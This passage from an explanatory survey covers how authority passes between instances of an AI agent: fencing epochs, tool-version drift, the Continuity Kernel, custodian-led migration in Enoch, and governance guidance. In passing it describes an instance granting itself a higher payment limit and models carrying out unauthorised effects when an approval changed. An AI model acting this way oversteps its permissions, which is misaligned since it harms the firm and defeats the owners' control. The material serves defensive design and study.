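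Even a proxy that handles every call can't recall a request it has already forwarded. Suppose A sent the payment at 4 seconds, just before it froze. Epoch 7 was current, so the proxy forwarded the request, which took 90 seconds to reach the bank. B raises the epoch at 32 seconds and asks the bank about the invoice, but the bank has no record of a payment. If B pays at 35 seconds, the supplier will be paid twice, because A's request still arrives at 94.

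The proxy can also pause between comparing an epoch and forwarding the request, so it has the same gap that A had. The gap should be shorter because the proxy never waits for a model, but its length has no upper limit.

The firm can at least make these cases visible. If the proxy records each request before forwarding it and marks it as finished when the bank replies, it can give B a list of unanswered requests when B takes over. The payment request from 4 seconds would be on that list, so B would have a reason not to pay at 35 seconds. B still couldn't tell whether the bank would eventually make the first payment, so the invoice would have to wait until the bank or a person settled the question.

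### When the tool has changed since the request

A current epoch shows that B is the rightful sender, but not that the tool still works as it did when the agent wrote the request. An agent may prepare a call, wait a day for approval, and send it after a software update. B may also inherit such a call from A. Suppose the assistant left out the currency because the payment tool defaulted to euros, and an update then changed the default to dollars. The supplier would receive the wrong amount, even though the request is valid and comes from the current owner.

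Kim and Kang (2026) found this fault in published software and named it schema-epoch drift in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*. One case is GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. If a request to create a code repository doesn't mention visibility, version 1.4 makes the repository private and version 1.3 makes it public. An agent that has read the description of version 1.4 and wants a private repository can correctly leave the setting out. If an operator rolls the server back to version 1.3 while the request awaits approval, the same request creates a public repository.

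Comparing the tools' descriptions doesn't always reveal the change. Two versions of DBHub, a database tool, had the same relevant description, but the older one altered a database in read-only mode and the newer one refused to. Kim and Kang also tested a hosted model with an artificial tool whose default changed while calls waited for permission. All 12 delayed calls had the changed effect.

The proposed remedy, *formation-consistent dispatch*, ties each call to the tool version the model had been given when it formed the call. Every version passes through up to four states.

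| State of the tool version | What an agent can do with it |
| :- | :- |
| ADVERTISED | Discover it and call it |
| HIDDEN_BUT_VALID | Send calls formed earlier, though new agents no longer find it |
| DRAINING | Finish calls that have already started, but start no others |
| STALE | Nothing; an earlier call fails unless it has an approved successor version |

A call starts with an *atomic admission* step, in which the gateway checks the call's credential and the state of the tool version, and records the call as running, all in one database transaction. If an operator begins to retire the version at the same moment, the database puts the two events in order. A call admitted before retirement begins stays with its version until it finishes, and the gateway refuses any call that comes after. A call with an unknown outcome keeps its version in the DRAINING state, even after a timeout, until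 the system has reliable evidence of what happened.

Permissions can become outdated in the same way, so the set of versions that may carry out a waiting call can shrink but never grow. When the model forms the call, it can name one successor version, which the gateway may use only once the original is STALE. Withdrawing permission before admission stops the call, but withdrawing it later does so only if a final guard at the tool checks again just before the effect.

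To test this, Kim and Kang replaced version 1.4 of the GitHub server with version 1.3 while six approved calls were waiting. Three calls explicitly requested a private repository, and three omitted the setting. Requiring the original version stopped all six. Allowing the replacement for every call completed all six, but the three that omitted the setting requested public repositories. Formation-consistent dispatch completed the three explicit calls and stopped the other three.

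In another of their tests, the original version became unreachable while a call might still have been running on it. This resembles the controller's problem with a silent instance. A simpler design switched to the successor in all 20 trials, while formation-consistent dispatch refused in all 20.

On three cloud machines, the protection added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call when calls ran one at a time, which hardly matters to an agent that waits seconds for its model to respond. With 32 calls at once, the system completed 62.7% as many requests per second as without the protection. That could matter to a company that runs thousands of agents through one gateway, but not to the accounts firm.

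The mechanism worked as designed in small trials that Kim and Kang set up themselves. Local recorders stood in for GitHub, and the final guard was inside a test service. A real bank would need its own guard or a proxy on the only route to it, which brings back the problem of requests already forwarded. The automatic judgement about successors also depends on people describing in advance what each tool can do. Those descriptions worked unchanged for 29 of 32 software releases, and the other three needed human review.

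The accounts assistant would therefore need two checks on each payment, one of the owner's epoch and one of the payment tool's version. If B inherits a call to a STALE version with no approved successor, B has to rebuild the call from the new description, and the firm may have to approve the same payment twice.

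## The view that a single accepted state record should decide

Fencing shows that a request comes from the current owner, but not that the owner was working from current information. Suppose B, the rightful owner under epoch 8, runs two background jobs that both read the memory file at noon. One job saves a supplier's new payment terms at 12:03. At 12:05 the other saves its copy of the file, which lacks the new terms, and erases them. Both saves carry epoch 8, so a store that compares only epochs accepts both.

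The alternative is to use the record of the agent's state to decide who has authority. The state has one accepted latest version, the *head*, and a change counts only if it builds on the head. The save at 12:05 would fail because it builds on a version that the 12:03 save had already replaced.

In *The Cognitive Continuity Test*, He and Yu (2026) build on their earlier design, the Continuity Kernel, which works this view out in detail. Models, tools and background workers can change the agent's state only by submitting proposals to the kernel, a small trusted program that accepts or refuses them. A version of the state belongs to the agent's history only if it can be reached from the current head by following the chain of accepted changes. A copy of the assistant's memory on an old server is therefore not part of that history merely because the copy is perfect.

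### What the record contains

The kernel keeps one record for each *branch*, a separate line of an agent's history. The accounts assistant has one branch.

| Field | Meaning | Before the handover from A to B |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Head | The latest accepted version | Version 17 |
| Status | Whether the branch is active or frozen for a handover | Active |
| Writer | Who may submit changes | A |
| Epoch | The current epoch | 7 |
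| Sequence number | A number that rises with each step of a handover | 21, after seven handovers of three steps each |
| Handover | A link to any handover in progress | None |
| Origin | The version from which somebody forked the branch, if any | None |

A fork gets its own branch. Its record lists the original's version as its origin but not as its parent, so the fork can't be mistaken for the original's next version. If two programs try to create the same branch at once, only one succeeds.

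### From proposal to outcome

An agent may need minutes to work out a change, and a database can't stay locked for that long. The kernel therefore separates slow preparation from a short transaction.

1. **Propose.** The proposal has its own identifier. It names the exact version it starts from, the change, the evidence the change needs, a deadline and any external effects.
2. **Prepare.** Software authenticates the proposer, collects the evidence and computes the new state. The head doesn't move, and other work can continue. A digital seal then ties the evidence and the new state to the proposal, so nobody can swap them later.
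3. **Activate.** In one short transaction, the kernel runs up to 17 checks in a fixed order. They cover the head, the writer, the epoch, the seal and the proposer's permission. The kernel checks twice that nothing has gone out of date, the second time immediately before it saves.
4. **Record.** The kernel stores one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Commit | Every check passes, and the new version becomes the head | B records a payment and attaches the bank's confirmation |
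| Reject | A check fails permanently | A proposes a change to a version that is no longer the head |
| Quarantine | Policy sets the new state aside, where nothing can reach it from the head | An unfamiliar address sends new bank details for a supplier |
| Defer | Required evidence is unavailable | The bank's system is down, so nobody can fetch the confirmation |

Each outcome is final for its identifier. If an instance loses the kernel's reply, it can resend the proposal and receive the recorded outcome. A different proposal under the same identifier fails, so a deferred change needs a new proposal with a new identifier once the bank is available again. Requests that fail authentication get no outcome, so a stranger cannot use up the assistant's identifiers.

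The Cognitive Continuity Test could do some of the checking during preparation. It examines a proposed change and its evidence, and returns VALID, INVALID or INDETERMINATE. In He and Yu's measurements on one machine, a simple check took a median of 6.21 milliseconds, rising to 421 milliseconds when each part of the agent's stored state held 1,024 records. These times exclude fetching evidence and saving the result. The kernel must still check the head after a VALID verdict, because a change that was valid when prepared remains historically valid after a newer version has overtaken it.

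### Two changes to version 17

Suppose somebody restores a copy of the assistant along with its credentials, so A and B both pass as the registered writer under epoch 7. The head is version 17.

1. A submits proposal P-301, which records that a supplier now accepts payment after 60 days. It names version 17 as its starting point.
2. B submits proposal P-302, which marks invoice 114 as "payment under way". It also names version 17.
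3. Both pass preparation, since each is a sensible change to version 17.
4. P-302 reaches the transaction first. The head is still version 17, so the kernel commits the change and version 18 becomes the head.
5. P-301 arrives, the kernel finds version 18 instead of version 17, and it rejects the proposal.
6. A reads version 18, prepares its change again and submits it as P-303. If nothing else has changed, it becomes version 19.

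The kernel rejected P-301, even though payment terms and invoice 114 are unrelated, because it compares whole versions and doesn't try to merge them. This is wasteful here, but it made A read B's note about invoice 114 before it could write anything. If both had proposed to pay that invoice, A would have learned of B's payment before making its own, provided the payment software acts only on entries in the accepted state. If A can use the bank token directly, the kernel can't stop it from paying.

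Two instances are still running after the sixth step, and they can keep taking turns to extend the record, so the agent has one history but two instances making decisions. He and Yu acknowledge that copied records can't identify a live instance, because an offline checker receives the same records from the original and from a complete clone. They therefore require a deployment to authenticate the running instance and also check its epoch, which determines who may propose the changes that the head puts in order.

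The kernel also runs no check when an instance only reads. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a failure in which one agent writes a ticket twice while another reads the first version and passes it on. The second agent wrote nothing, so a check limited to writes never examined what it had read. Similarly, an instance could read version 17 and use it to answer a supplier's email after version 18 had become the head, unless the firm required the answer to go through a proposal too.

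### The cost of doing the work again

Rejecting an outdated proposal can discard minutes of model time. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this waste under optimistic concurrency control, an established database method that lets everyone work without waiting, checks for conflicts at the end and makes one of the conflicting parties start again. Across ten workloads in which several agents changed the same things, agents had to start again 0.95 times per trial on average. They ran at 0.93 times the speed of agents taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

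The Continuity Kernel might do worse on those workloads because any commit on a branch makes every waiting proposal on that branch out of date, whereas optimistic concurrency control makes an agent start again only if something it read has changed. Locks aren't an obvious improvement. With a standard locking method, Lyu and colleagues found 0.81 deadlocks per trial and a speed only 1.04 times that of having agents take turns. They propose telling the affected agent about the conflict so that it can repair its own work. This proposal fits the view that instances can share authority.

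These workloads were built to produce conflicts, whereas the accounts assistant normally has one writer and should rarely have to repeat anything. A firm that expects frequent conflicts could also divide the state into smaller units. *MemTX* (2026) commits single beliefs, which pass through several stages before the agent may treat them as safe to act on, and *MemTxn* (2026) commits single memory updates that a source supports. Smaller units would presumably conflict less often, but committing each one separately doesn't establish which complete version of the agent is current.

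### Why permission comes from the earlier version

A proposal can change the agent's permissions as well as its memory. Suppose the firm lets the assistant schedule payments of up to €500, and an instance proposes a version 18 that raises the limit to €5,000 and schedules a payment of €3,000. The rules in version 18 allow the payment, so if the kernel checked the proposal against those rules, any instance could grant itself the permissions it needed.

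The kernel applies the rules in force before the change. It rejects this proposal because version 17 doesn't allow the assistant to raise the limit or schedule the payment. The firm's owner can raise the limit in a separate proposal, and the assistant can schedule the payment after that proposal commits. A branch's first version has no predecessor, so the kernel checks its creation against a separate set of existing rules.

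He and Yu prove that a test can't enforce authorisation if it judges a proposal only by its result, for example by accepting whichever instance has the right memories. Suppose two proposals lead to exactly the same state, but an authorised person signed one and somebody the rules exclude signed the other. A test that examines only the resulting state gets the same input both times, so it must accept both with the same probability. If it never accepts the unauthorised proposal, it never accepts the authorised one either. This holds even if the test inspects the whole state.

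The firm may also withdraw a permission while the assistant is preparing a change, so the kernel checks permission again during the transaction. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 advisories about security flaws, since fixed, in three deployed agent products. In five, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. In the other 12, the facts had not changed, but the approval had never covered what the agent did. A later check would not have been enough in those 12 cases, because the software also had to compare the approval with the exact effect. The kernel's proposals allow for this comparison by listing their effects before the seal is applied.

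Santos-Grueiro also gave five models the authorisation rule in their prompts. Three avoided nearly all unauthorised effects when told promptly that an approval had changed. Without notice, all five usually went ahead, even when they could have discovered the change by reading. This is good evidence for putting the check in software outside the model.

### Handing the agent to another writer

A handover from A to B has three main steps.

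1. **Prepare.** The kernel names B as the next writer and reserves epoch 8. A can keep working.
2. **Fence.** The kernel removes A as writer, freezes the branch and raises the epoch from 7 to 8. Nobody can now change the agent's state.
3. **Activate.** B submits a proposal based on the frozen head. When it commits, B becomes the writer and the branch is active again.

The order of these steps matters if a crash interrupts them. A crash between the second and third steps leaves the agent with no writer, which stops work but can't produce conflicting changes. If the kernel activated B before fencing A, a crash in between would leave two writers. If B fails, the kernel can name a third instance under epoch 9.

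The fence also applies only to the version for which the handover was prepared. If A commits version 18 after the kernel has prepared a handover at version 17, the fence fails, and somebody must cancel the handover and prepare it again at version 18. This stops B from starting from a version that A has since extended.

A doesn't have to cooperate or even be reachable, because the kernel changes its own record. But a person or a controller with a timeout still has to decide when to start the takeover. If A turns out to have been healthy, the firm loses A's unfinished work and waits while B takes over, but the record stays intact.

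### Bringing back old content without old rights

Restoring a checkpoint usually means replacing the current state with the old copy. The kernel instead adds a new version after the current head:

X′ = Restore_M(X_c, X_k) and Γ′ = Γ_c

Here X_c is the current state, X_k is the checkpoint and M lists the parts to restore. Those parts take their values from the checkpoint, converted to the current format if necessary, and everything else stays as it is. Γ is the agent's authority, which keeps its current value. M can't include permissions, policies, revocations, the writer, the epoch or the stage of a handover.

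Suppose a forged email has filled version 40 with false notes, and the firm wants to restore the supplier notes from version 17. Since version 17, the firm has lowered the payment limit from €500 to €200, revoked an old credential and moved the assistant from A to B. Version 41 restores the old notes but keeps the €200 limit, the revocation and B as the writer. Putting the whole old file back would have restored the €500 limit and named A as the writer again. Versions 18 to 40 stay in the history, so the firm can still investigate what the assistant did while it relied on the false notes.

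Ordinary payment records aren't among the protected fields. If the firm includes them in M, version 41 will list invoices paid since version 17 as unpaid. The kernel keeps a separate list of the identifiers of effects it has accepted and rejects any reuse, but an instance relying on version 41 may give the second payment a new identifier.

After a crash, the firm wants to lose nothing, so recovery follows a different rule. He and Yu require the new instance to load the checkpoint and replay every accepted change after it, up to the last active version, before it regains authority. In the invoice example, B started from the last checkpoint without this replay, so it could have missed any change A had committed since then.

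### What the check of the design covered

The kernel's designers modelled its rules in a short Python program, which tried every available sequence of up to seven steps. The model had one branch, an honest proposer and an adversary, one current writer and two possible successors, 13 proposal identifiers, and four effect identifiers. Its steps included competing proposals, changed permissions, missing evidence, handovers, and restorations.

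The search reached 2,808,230 distinct states through 5,526,474 transitions that changed the state. None of the states violated the rules the designers had encoded, such as that each version has at most one accepted successor. The search also reached every situation on the designers' list, including cancelled handovers and self-authorising proposals. This makes the result more convincing, because the search could only find faults in situations it reached.

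Within its bounds, this check is stronger evidence than a set of tests because it covers every sequence of the modelled steps. But the bounds are tight. The interrupted handover from A to B takes six steps (a preparation, a commit by A, a cancellation, a second preparation, a fence and an activation), not counting the failed fence. About 81% of the states were at the seventh step, where the program checked the states themselves but not what could follow from them. It would have missed a fault that needs eight steps or two branches.

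The result also depends on assumptions about the system around the kernel. Every change must go through the kernel, so no instance may hold a password that lets it edit the head directly. The database must save all parts of a commit or none, and must keep what it has saved. Signing keys must stay secret, identifiers must never be reused, and the kernel needs a trustworthy clock for its deadlines. An agent that can run any command on the database's machine may well break the first assumption. The model also treats activation as one indivisible step, so it leaves out network failures and database crashes halfway through a save.

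None of these results comes from a deployed agent. He and Yu state that they haven't implemented the link between their checker and the kernel, or measured behaviour under concurrency, network partitions or crashes. The proportion of proposals that the model rejected depends only on the moves that the designers gave it, so it doesn't predict how often real instances would collide.

Even a faithful implementation would leave three problems unsolved. The design doesn't guarantee availability, so the assistant can't record anything while the database is down or a handover is incomplete. The system can't include a bank payment in its own transaction, or reverse one. It also doesn't check whether a memory is true. If a forged email passes the firm's evidence rules, the kernel will commit the false bank details along with an accurate record of where they came from.

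In He and Yu's synthetic tests, a simplified checker that examined only the version chain and its signatures accepted 80% of the invalid changes. A correct history is therefore little evidence that the content is valid. The full checker classified all 576 standard cases correctly, but the labels came from the same policy that it enforced. This result shows that the checker follows its specification, but doesn't show that it can recognise a false claim about the world.

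### What current memory systems leave out

The kernel depends on a store that keeps permissions, versions and outcomes in explicit fields. The Always-On Evaluation Protocol, a pilot test by Ding and colleagues, tests whether memory systems keep such information. In one episode, a user sets a billing value, the system restarts and receives the same write again, a collaborator proposes a different value, and the owner then asks for deletion. Besides the final answer, which is all an ordinary memory test would check, the protocol checks whether the deleted value survives anywhere in memory and whether the permission behind each action was still valid.

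The test software sends each system a stream of events, after removing any fields that would reveal the right outcome. It then asks neutral questions and checks whether the system followed the rules, without relying on the system's own account or a language model judge. It scores duties, such as recording a deletion or reporting a conflict, separately from prohibitions, such as the ban on revealing a deleted value.

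Ding and colleagues ran seven systems through nine fault patterns. The five ordinary memory systems all used the same small language model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| System | Duties met, of 15 | Prohibitions respected, of 41 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Reference program that applies the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Three stores that keep the full text of events (same score each) | 7 | 40 |
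| Store that extracts short facts, modelled on the memory package Mem0 | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0's own package, run locally | 3 | 36 |

The two scores have to be separate because a system with no memory can't reveal anything. The system with no memory passed 77 of the protocol's 92 checks overall, as many as the store modelled on Mem0 and four more than Mem0's own package.

The three full-text stores passed and failed the same duties, although one took the most recent events, one put everything in the prompt, and one searched by similarity of meaning. They usually detected deletions, because the text mentioned them. They failed to report the current permission epoch after a revocation, block a task that relied on an old permission, report a conflict or log a rollback. The stores that extracted facts did worse because extraction discarded details such as the permission epoch and the trustworthiness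 of the source. In two episodes, Mem0's package brought back a deleted billing address and an attacker's address.

The gap persisted when the researchers changed the set-up. With the whole event stream in the prompt, four models from three families met between four and seven duties. Five runs with random sampling met between six and eight. In three longer episodes based on realistic office and payment tasks, the reference program met all nine duties, the full-text stores met four, and the store modelled on Mem0 met two. The researchers also recorded real calls to AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and added untrusted instructions to them. In that test, the reference program met all seven duties and the other systems met between three and six.

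The reference program applies the protocol's own rules, so its perfect scores show only that a system can meet the duties. The models in the comparison of readers had at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. A much stronger model might work out the current permission epoch for itself if its prompt contained every event. Ding and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they warn against using the scores to rank products.

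The pilot didn't test the Continuity Kernel or run two instances of one agent at the same time. It also doesn't explain why the stores that extract facts did so badly. Ding and colleagues propose giving such a store a permission epoch, a list of deletions and a trust level for each source, then repeating the nine patterns, but they haven't yet run this experiment. If the scores rose close to the reference program's, developers could fix these stores by adding metadata. If the scores stayed low, extraction would probably be destroying information that the added metadata can't replace.

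## The view that a human custodian should appoint the successor

The Continuity Kernel can pass authority from A to B without both ever having permission to write at the same time, but somebody still has to pick B. Software sometimes has no basis for that choice. Suppose the accounts firm moves its assistant from a laptop to a desktop, and a month later an employee starts the old copy on the laptop. Both copies work, and both have the assistant's name and its notes on suppliers.

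In their study of moving agents between machines, Zhao and Zhao point out that a test of names, memories or behaviour could identify the wrong copy as the successor. The copy on the laptop can answer questions about its past correctly because it has the same memories, and the copy on the desktop may sound less like the old assistant if the firm changed its model during the move. They treat the successor as the copy that has a traceable line of descent and the authority to continue, and their design relies on a human custodian to keep that authority in one place.

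*Code Is the Body* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) defines the custodian as the person who possesses the agent's software and private data and decides which changes to the software become official. The paper assumes this person is the user.

### What makes it the same agent

Three parts of an agent must survive a move. *Identity* is the record of its name and ancestry. *Memory* is what it has learned and its current tasks. The *software body* is a versioned collection of code, prompts, tools, skills, policies and tests. The firm can replace everything else, including the model.

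Zhao and Zhao accept that the model and harness largely determine what an agent can do at a given moment, and claim only that replacing them need not break the line of authorised succession. If a firm's assistant starts misreading invoices after a change of model, it doesn't help the firm that the assistant is officially the same one. But the definition works well for deciding who may use the bank token, because software can compare two identity records exactly, whereas nobody can say how far an agent's behaviour may change before it becomes a different agent.

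A custodian who wants a second agent can create a *descendant* instead of a successor. This fork copies only the parent's body, so it starts without the supplier notes or the bank token.

### The six steps of a migration

Zhao and Zhao built their design into an open-source agent called Enoch. A move has six steps.

1. **Quiesce and fence.** The old instance stops at a safe point, and the export marks its installation so that it refuses to start again.
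2. **Checkpoint.** The software saves the agent's identity, memory, body version and unfinished tasks, with hashes, short codes that reveal any later change to a file.
3. **Validate.** The new host checks what it has received and rejects missing or corrupt files, or the wrong version of the body.
4. **Bind.** The operator connects the agent to its new model, harness, host or chat channel. If the new set-up lacks a permission that the agent needs, the agent must refuse the work that depends on it. Extra permissions need separate approval.
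5. **Rehydrate.** The new installation loads the identity, memory and body.
6. **Verify and resume.** The software checks that it has loaded the right agent, and the agent continues its task from the checkpoint under a higher epoch.

As in the kernel, the fence goes up before the new instance starts, so a failed move leaves the agent stopped instead of running twice. But the first step needs access to the old host. In the invoice example, A has frozen and may be unreachable, so nobody can bring it to a safe point or mark its installation. The protocol therefore suits planned moves much better than crashes. After a crash, the custodian has to find another way to confirm that the old instance won't continue.

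### The six invariants

Every move must also preserve six conditions, which Zhao and Zhao call continuity invariants. They list the evidence for each one and what their tests left out.

| What must hold | How Enoch checks it | What no trial covered |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The identity stays the same | Requires an exact match with the installed identity record | An approved change of identity, or two conflicting lines of descent |
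| Memory and tasks continue | Keeps the history, task identifiers and checkpoint, and rejects corrupt files | A crash while converting saved state |
| The body version stays fixed | Rejects an import with a different body | A move combined with a change to the body |
| Only the authorised successor continues | Rejects old epochs and installations that have exported the agent | A crash during an external effect, or a copy detached from the system |
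| The agent acts only within its new permissions | Checks permissions before an effect and reports missing ones | A live move that removed a permission |
| The agent doesn't confuse itself with its software | Loads its own identity and the description of its body separately | Surroundings that suggest a different name |

The fourth invariant, on authority, depends on three mechanisms that cover different areas. The first is a lock on each installation that runs through Muse, a chat-based assistant used in the experiments. The lock stops anyone from launching a second copy there. If the supervising program exits but the program it started keeps running, that program still holds the lock.

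The second mechanism works within a single installation. Enoch checks the epoch before a guarded effect and holds a lock on the epoch while it does so. This closes much of the gap between A's last check and its payment, because nobody can raise the epoch in between. However, an instance that freezes while holding the lock presumably also blocks its replacement.

Neither lock extends to another host. When the assistant moves to a new host, authority depends on the fence at the old installation and on an epoch number that travels with the exported files. If the old host's epoch is f and the new host's last recorded epoch is g, the new instance must take an epoch of at least max(f, g) + 1. For example, if a laptop at epoch 8 transfers the assistant to a desktop that last ran it at epoch 3, the desktop must start at epoch 9 or higher.

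### Why going back needs a person

If the desktop proves unsuitable, the firm may want to return to the laptop, which is fenced. Enoch removes the fence only after an operator has decided that no instance is active on the desktop. The software doesn't query the desktop, and a lack of response wouldn't prove that no instance was active there.

If the operator is wrong, both machines run the assistant, and both pass their own checks because each compares its epoch with a local record. They could even have the same epoch, since the laptop stopped at 8 and could restart at 9, which the desktop may already be using. In that case, a payment tool that compares epochs couldn't tell them apart.

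In Enoch, a person decides whether to accept a change to the body, but if the agent then fails its health checks, the program automatically restores the earlier version. Unlike appointing a successor, undoing an update is safe to automate because the change happens inside one installation, so no second host could be running the discarded version.

### What the experiments covered

In the first of three kinds of live study, Zhao and Zhao followed an established agent with real memories as it moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the chat service Slack. They then replaced Codex with Claude Code, and later Slack with Telegram. The agent kept its identity, its memory, its body version and 22 historical task IDs, and its epoch rose from 8 to 14 over the successive exports, activations and starts. But it had no unfinished task or pending external effect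 when it moved. The researchers confirmed that it started a session and delivered a startup message on Telegram, but they didn't test whether it could answer a user there.

A second study tested moving an unfinished task from a laptop to a desktop. The agent on the laptop put four records into a standard form, saved the result and stopped. The desktop imported nine files, checked the saved result and continued the task, adding up the records correctly without repeating the first stage. The laptop would not restart the agent. The agent's long-term memory was empty, so the task record was the only real work that moved.

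In the third study, an agent moved from Codex to Muse and back. Codex added three numbers, Muse multiplied the subtotal, and a new Codex installation had to recall the result and a marker saved in memory on each side. After one qualifying run, the researchers completed five supervised round trips and five controls, in which the agent did the same arithmetic in Codex without moving. All succeeded on the first attempt. Counting the qualifying run and a planned interruption, seven Codex and seven Muse installations exported an agent, and all fourteen refused to run it again.

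That refusal would stop the old laptop in the firm's office, so it is the most relevant result for authority. The five round trips are weaker evidence of reliability, since a procedure that fails one time in ten would pass five trials in a row 59% of the time. The researchers separately report an earlier pilot that needed an operator to recover it.

In the planned interruption, the researchers killed the Muse worker after it had received a request but before it replied. The recovery software confirmed that the worker had exited, then paused the task and left its checkpoint unchanged. A second worker then completed the task once. The software rejected a reply submitted with the first attempt's identifier. But that identifier was for a single request and wasn't an epoch. The test therefore shows that Enoch can discard a late answer, but not that it can block a former owner on another host.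 The worker was also known to be dead, whereas A in the invoice example is alive but silent.

The studies therefore support only the claim that an agent's records can survive a carefully supervised move. An operator relayed Muse's part through its chat window, and the tasks were simple sums that needed no tools. Zhao and Zhao collected and checked the records themselves, though they published the raw records of the Muse study. They never crashed an agent during an external effect, and the hosts shared no lock, so the studies did not test whether the supplier would be paid only once.

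### What a person can settle

A custodian can find out things that a controller can't. When A falls silent, the firm's owner can unplug the machine, ask the hosting company to destroy it, or phone the bank about the invoice. Someone who only watches the controller's dashboard sees just the information the controller already has. The custodian's judgement is therefore most useful when they also have physical or contractual power over the old host.

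In other cases, the records are complete but don't determine which copy should take over. If two healthy copies have worked separately for a week, each may have useful notes and a complete history, and the firm has to choose between them according to what it needs.

Waiting for a human to appoint the successor causes delay. With a 30-second lease, B took over at 32 seconds. If A froze at 11 pm and the owner read the alert at 8 am, the firm would have no assistant for nine hours. The wait would hardly matter for an invoice due next week, but it would be a serious failure for an agent that answers emergency calls from tenants.

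People also act on outdated information. The owner might find the desktop switched off at 10:00 and remove the laptop's fence at 10:05, not knowing that a colleague had turned the desktop on at 10:03. The same gap between checking and acting defeats a lease check. The owner could close it by disconnecting the desktop first, but not by checking more carefully.

Frequent requests make such mistakes more likely. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked before. It suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, since a low rate may mean they approve everything without reading. This would reveal little about handovers, because most are probably legitimate and even a careful custodian would rarely reject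 one. IMDA also suggests a written justification before a high-risk decision, which fits handovers better. Enoch could ask the operator to state how they know the desktop has stopped.

The custodian also relies on the agent's records to choose a successor. Zhao and Zhao concede that Enoch's task and lineage records aren't tamper-evident, and that the part of the program that edits the agent's software has broader file access than a production system should allow. A faulty or compromised agent might therefore alter those records.

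### Which person decides

Treating the user as custodian works for somebody who runs a personal agent on their own computer. In the accounts firm, an employee uses the assistant, the firm deploys it, and another company may host it. These parties could disagree about which copy should continue.

Official guidance mostly assigns responsibility to the deploying organisation. IMDA holds that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It recommends tying each agent's identity to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, and making its permissions non-transferable by default. Read strictly, this would require the firm to give B its own permission instead of letting it inherit A's. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the revised framework also separates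 the duties of platform providers from those of system providers and app developers.

Six cyber-security agencies from five countries take a similar approach in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their own policies, to compare a register of approved agents with those actually running, and to make agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. These measures would help a firm discover an unexpected instance and decide who answers for any damage it causes. But deciding who is accountable for an agent's actions doesn't by itself determine who may choose between two copies, so the firm's policy also has to name that person.

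Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's service for managing agents' identities inside an organisation, divides the custodian's powers more precisely.

| Role | Main responsibility | Can disable the agent's identity | Can re-enable it | Required |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Owner | Configuration and credentials | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sponsor | Whether the organisation still needs the agent | Yes | No | At least one |
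| Manager | Requesting access for agents that report to them | No | No | No |

Microsoft's documentation was unclear until recently about whether sponsors can re-enable an identity. In the edition for Microsoft's Chinese cloud, one passage reserves this power for owners, but another lists it among a sponsor's powers. EntraDiff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), part of a website that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records a September revision that bars sponsors from re-enabling or restoring an identity, so an owner or administrator must do it.

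It makes sense to let more people stop an agent than restart it, since a restart can create a second claimant. But this arrangement gives nobody the custodian's whole role, because the sponsor decides whether the agent should continue and somebody else has to restart it. Microsoft even allows the owner to be a program, so that another service can manage agents without involving a person. If A and B share an identity, disabling it would presumably stop both, so it doesn't help the firm choose between them.

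An agent identity can have up to 100 sponsors, including groups whose members all have the same rights, so two people could give conflicting orders about the same agent. A firm with several custodians therefore needs a record that accepts only one appointment at a time. That record is again a controller of the kind the custodian was supposed to direct.

Custody can also pass to someone who doesn't know they have it. When a sponsor leaves, responsibility for the agent moves automatically to the sponsor's manager. Microsoft warns that unless the organisation has set up notifications, nobody receives an alert, and the agent keeps running with its old permissions. If the agent crashed the next day, the manager entitled to appoint its successor might never have heard of it.

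The model's vendor and the hosting company have less claim to choose the successor. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the vendor logs sessions and accounts but can't observe the software that the agent's operator runs. The vendor might notice two sessions under one account, but it couldn't tell which one the firm had authorised. Commercial terms deal mainly with losses. Reworked, a trade publication, reports that the major enterprise AI providers disclaim warranties about accuracy and typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees. Such clauses limit what the firm could recover after a double payment, but they don't establish whether the host may restart A without asking.

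Outside services may not accept the custodian's choice either. *Delegation Rights* (2026) asks whether the user, the platform, or a certification scheme should have the final say over an agent acting in the user's account. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that the user should, because an agent, like a browser, is only another means of exercising a right the user already has. On that argument, the bank would have no more say over replacing A with B than over a change of browser. But at an early stage of a case, an American court rejected the claim that an agent necessarily inherits its user's permission to access a platform. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), the court's injunction is on hold during an appeal, so the question remains open.

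The firm could fill some of these gaps with a contract that names a custodian and a deputy and forbids the hosting company to restart an old copy without their consent. But Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part I* explains that while contracts can allocate responsibility for an agent, they can't always override statutes or remove basic duties to third parties. If the custodian appoints the wrong copy and it sends a supplier's bank details to a stranger, the firm can't rely on its agreement with the host to answer the supplier's claim.

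## The view that several instances can share authority

On every view so far, only one instance should end up in charge. But if A and B are both healthy, the firm could let both work and combine their output.

The case for shared authority is strongest when there is plenty of separate work. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) describes a program of the same name that coordinates agents writing to shared text. On a set of coding tasks, four agents took 5.3 seconds working at once and 22.1 seconds taking turns. Sixteen agents took 5.5 seconds instead of 99.1. In another of Khan's tests, however, agents working in parallel through S-Bus completed 70 to 74% of their tasks, while AutoGen, a framework in which a supervising agent puts the subtasks in order, completed 88 to 90%.

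Instances that share authority can also keep working when the network between them fails. Under a lease, an instance that loses contact with the controller must soon stop, even if it can still reach the bank and every supplier. A firm that can merge two instances' notes also doesn't have to throw away what one of them has learned.

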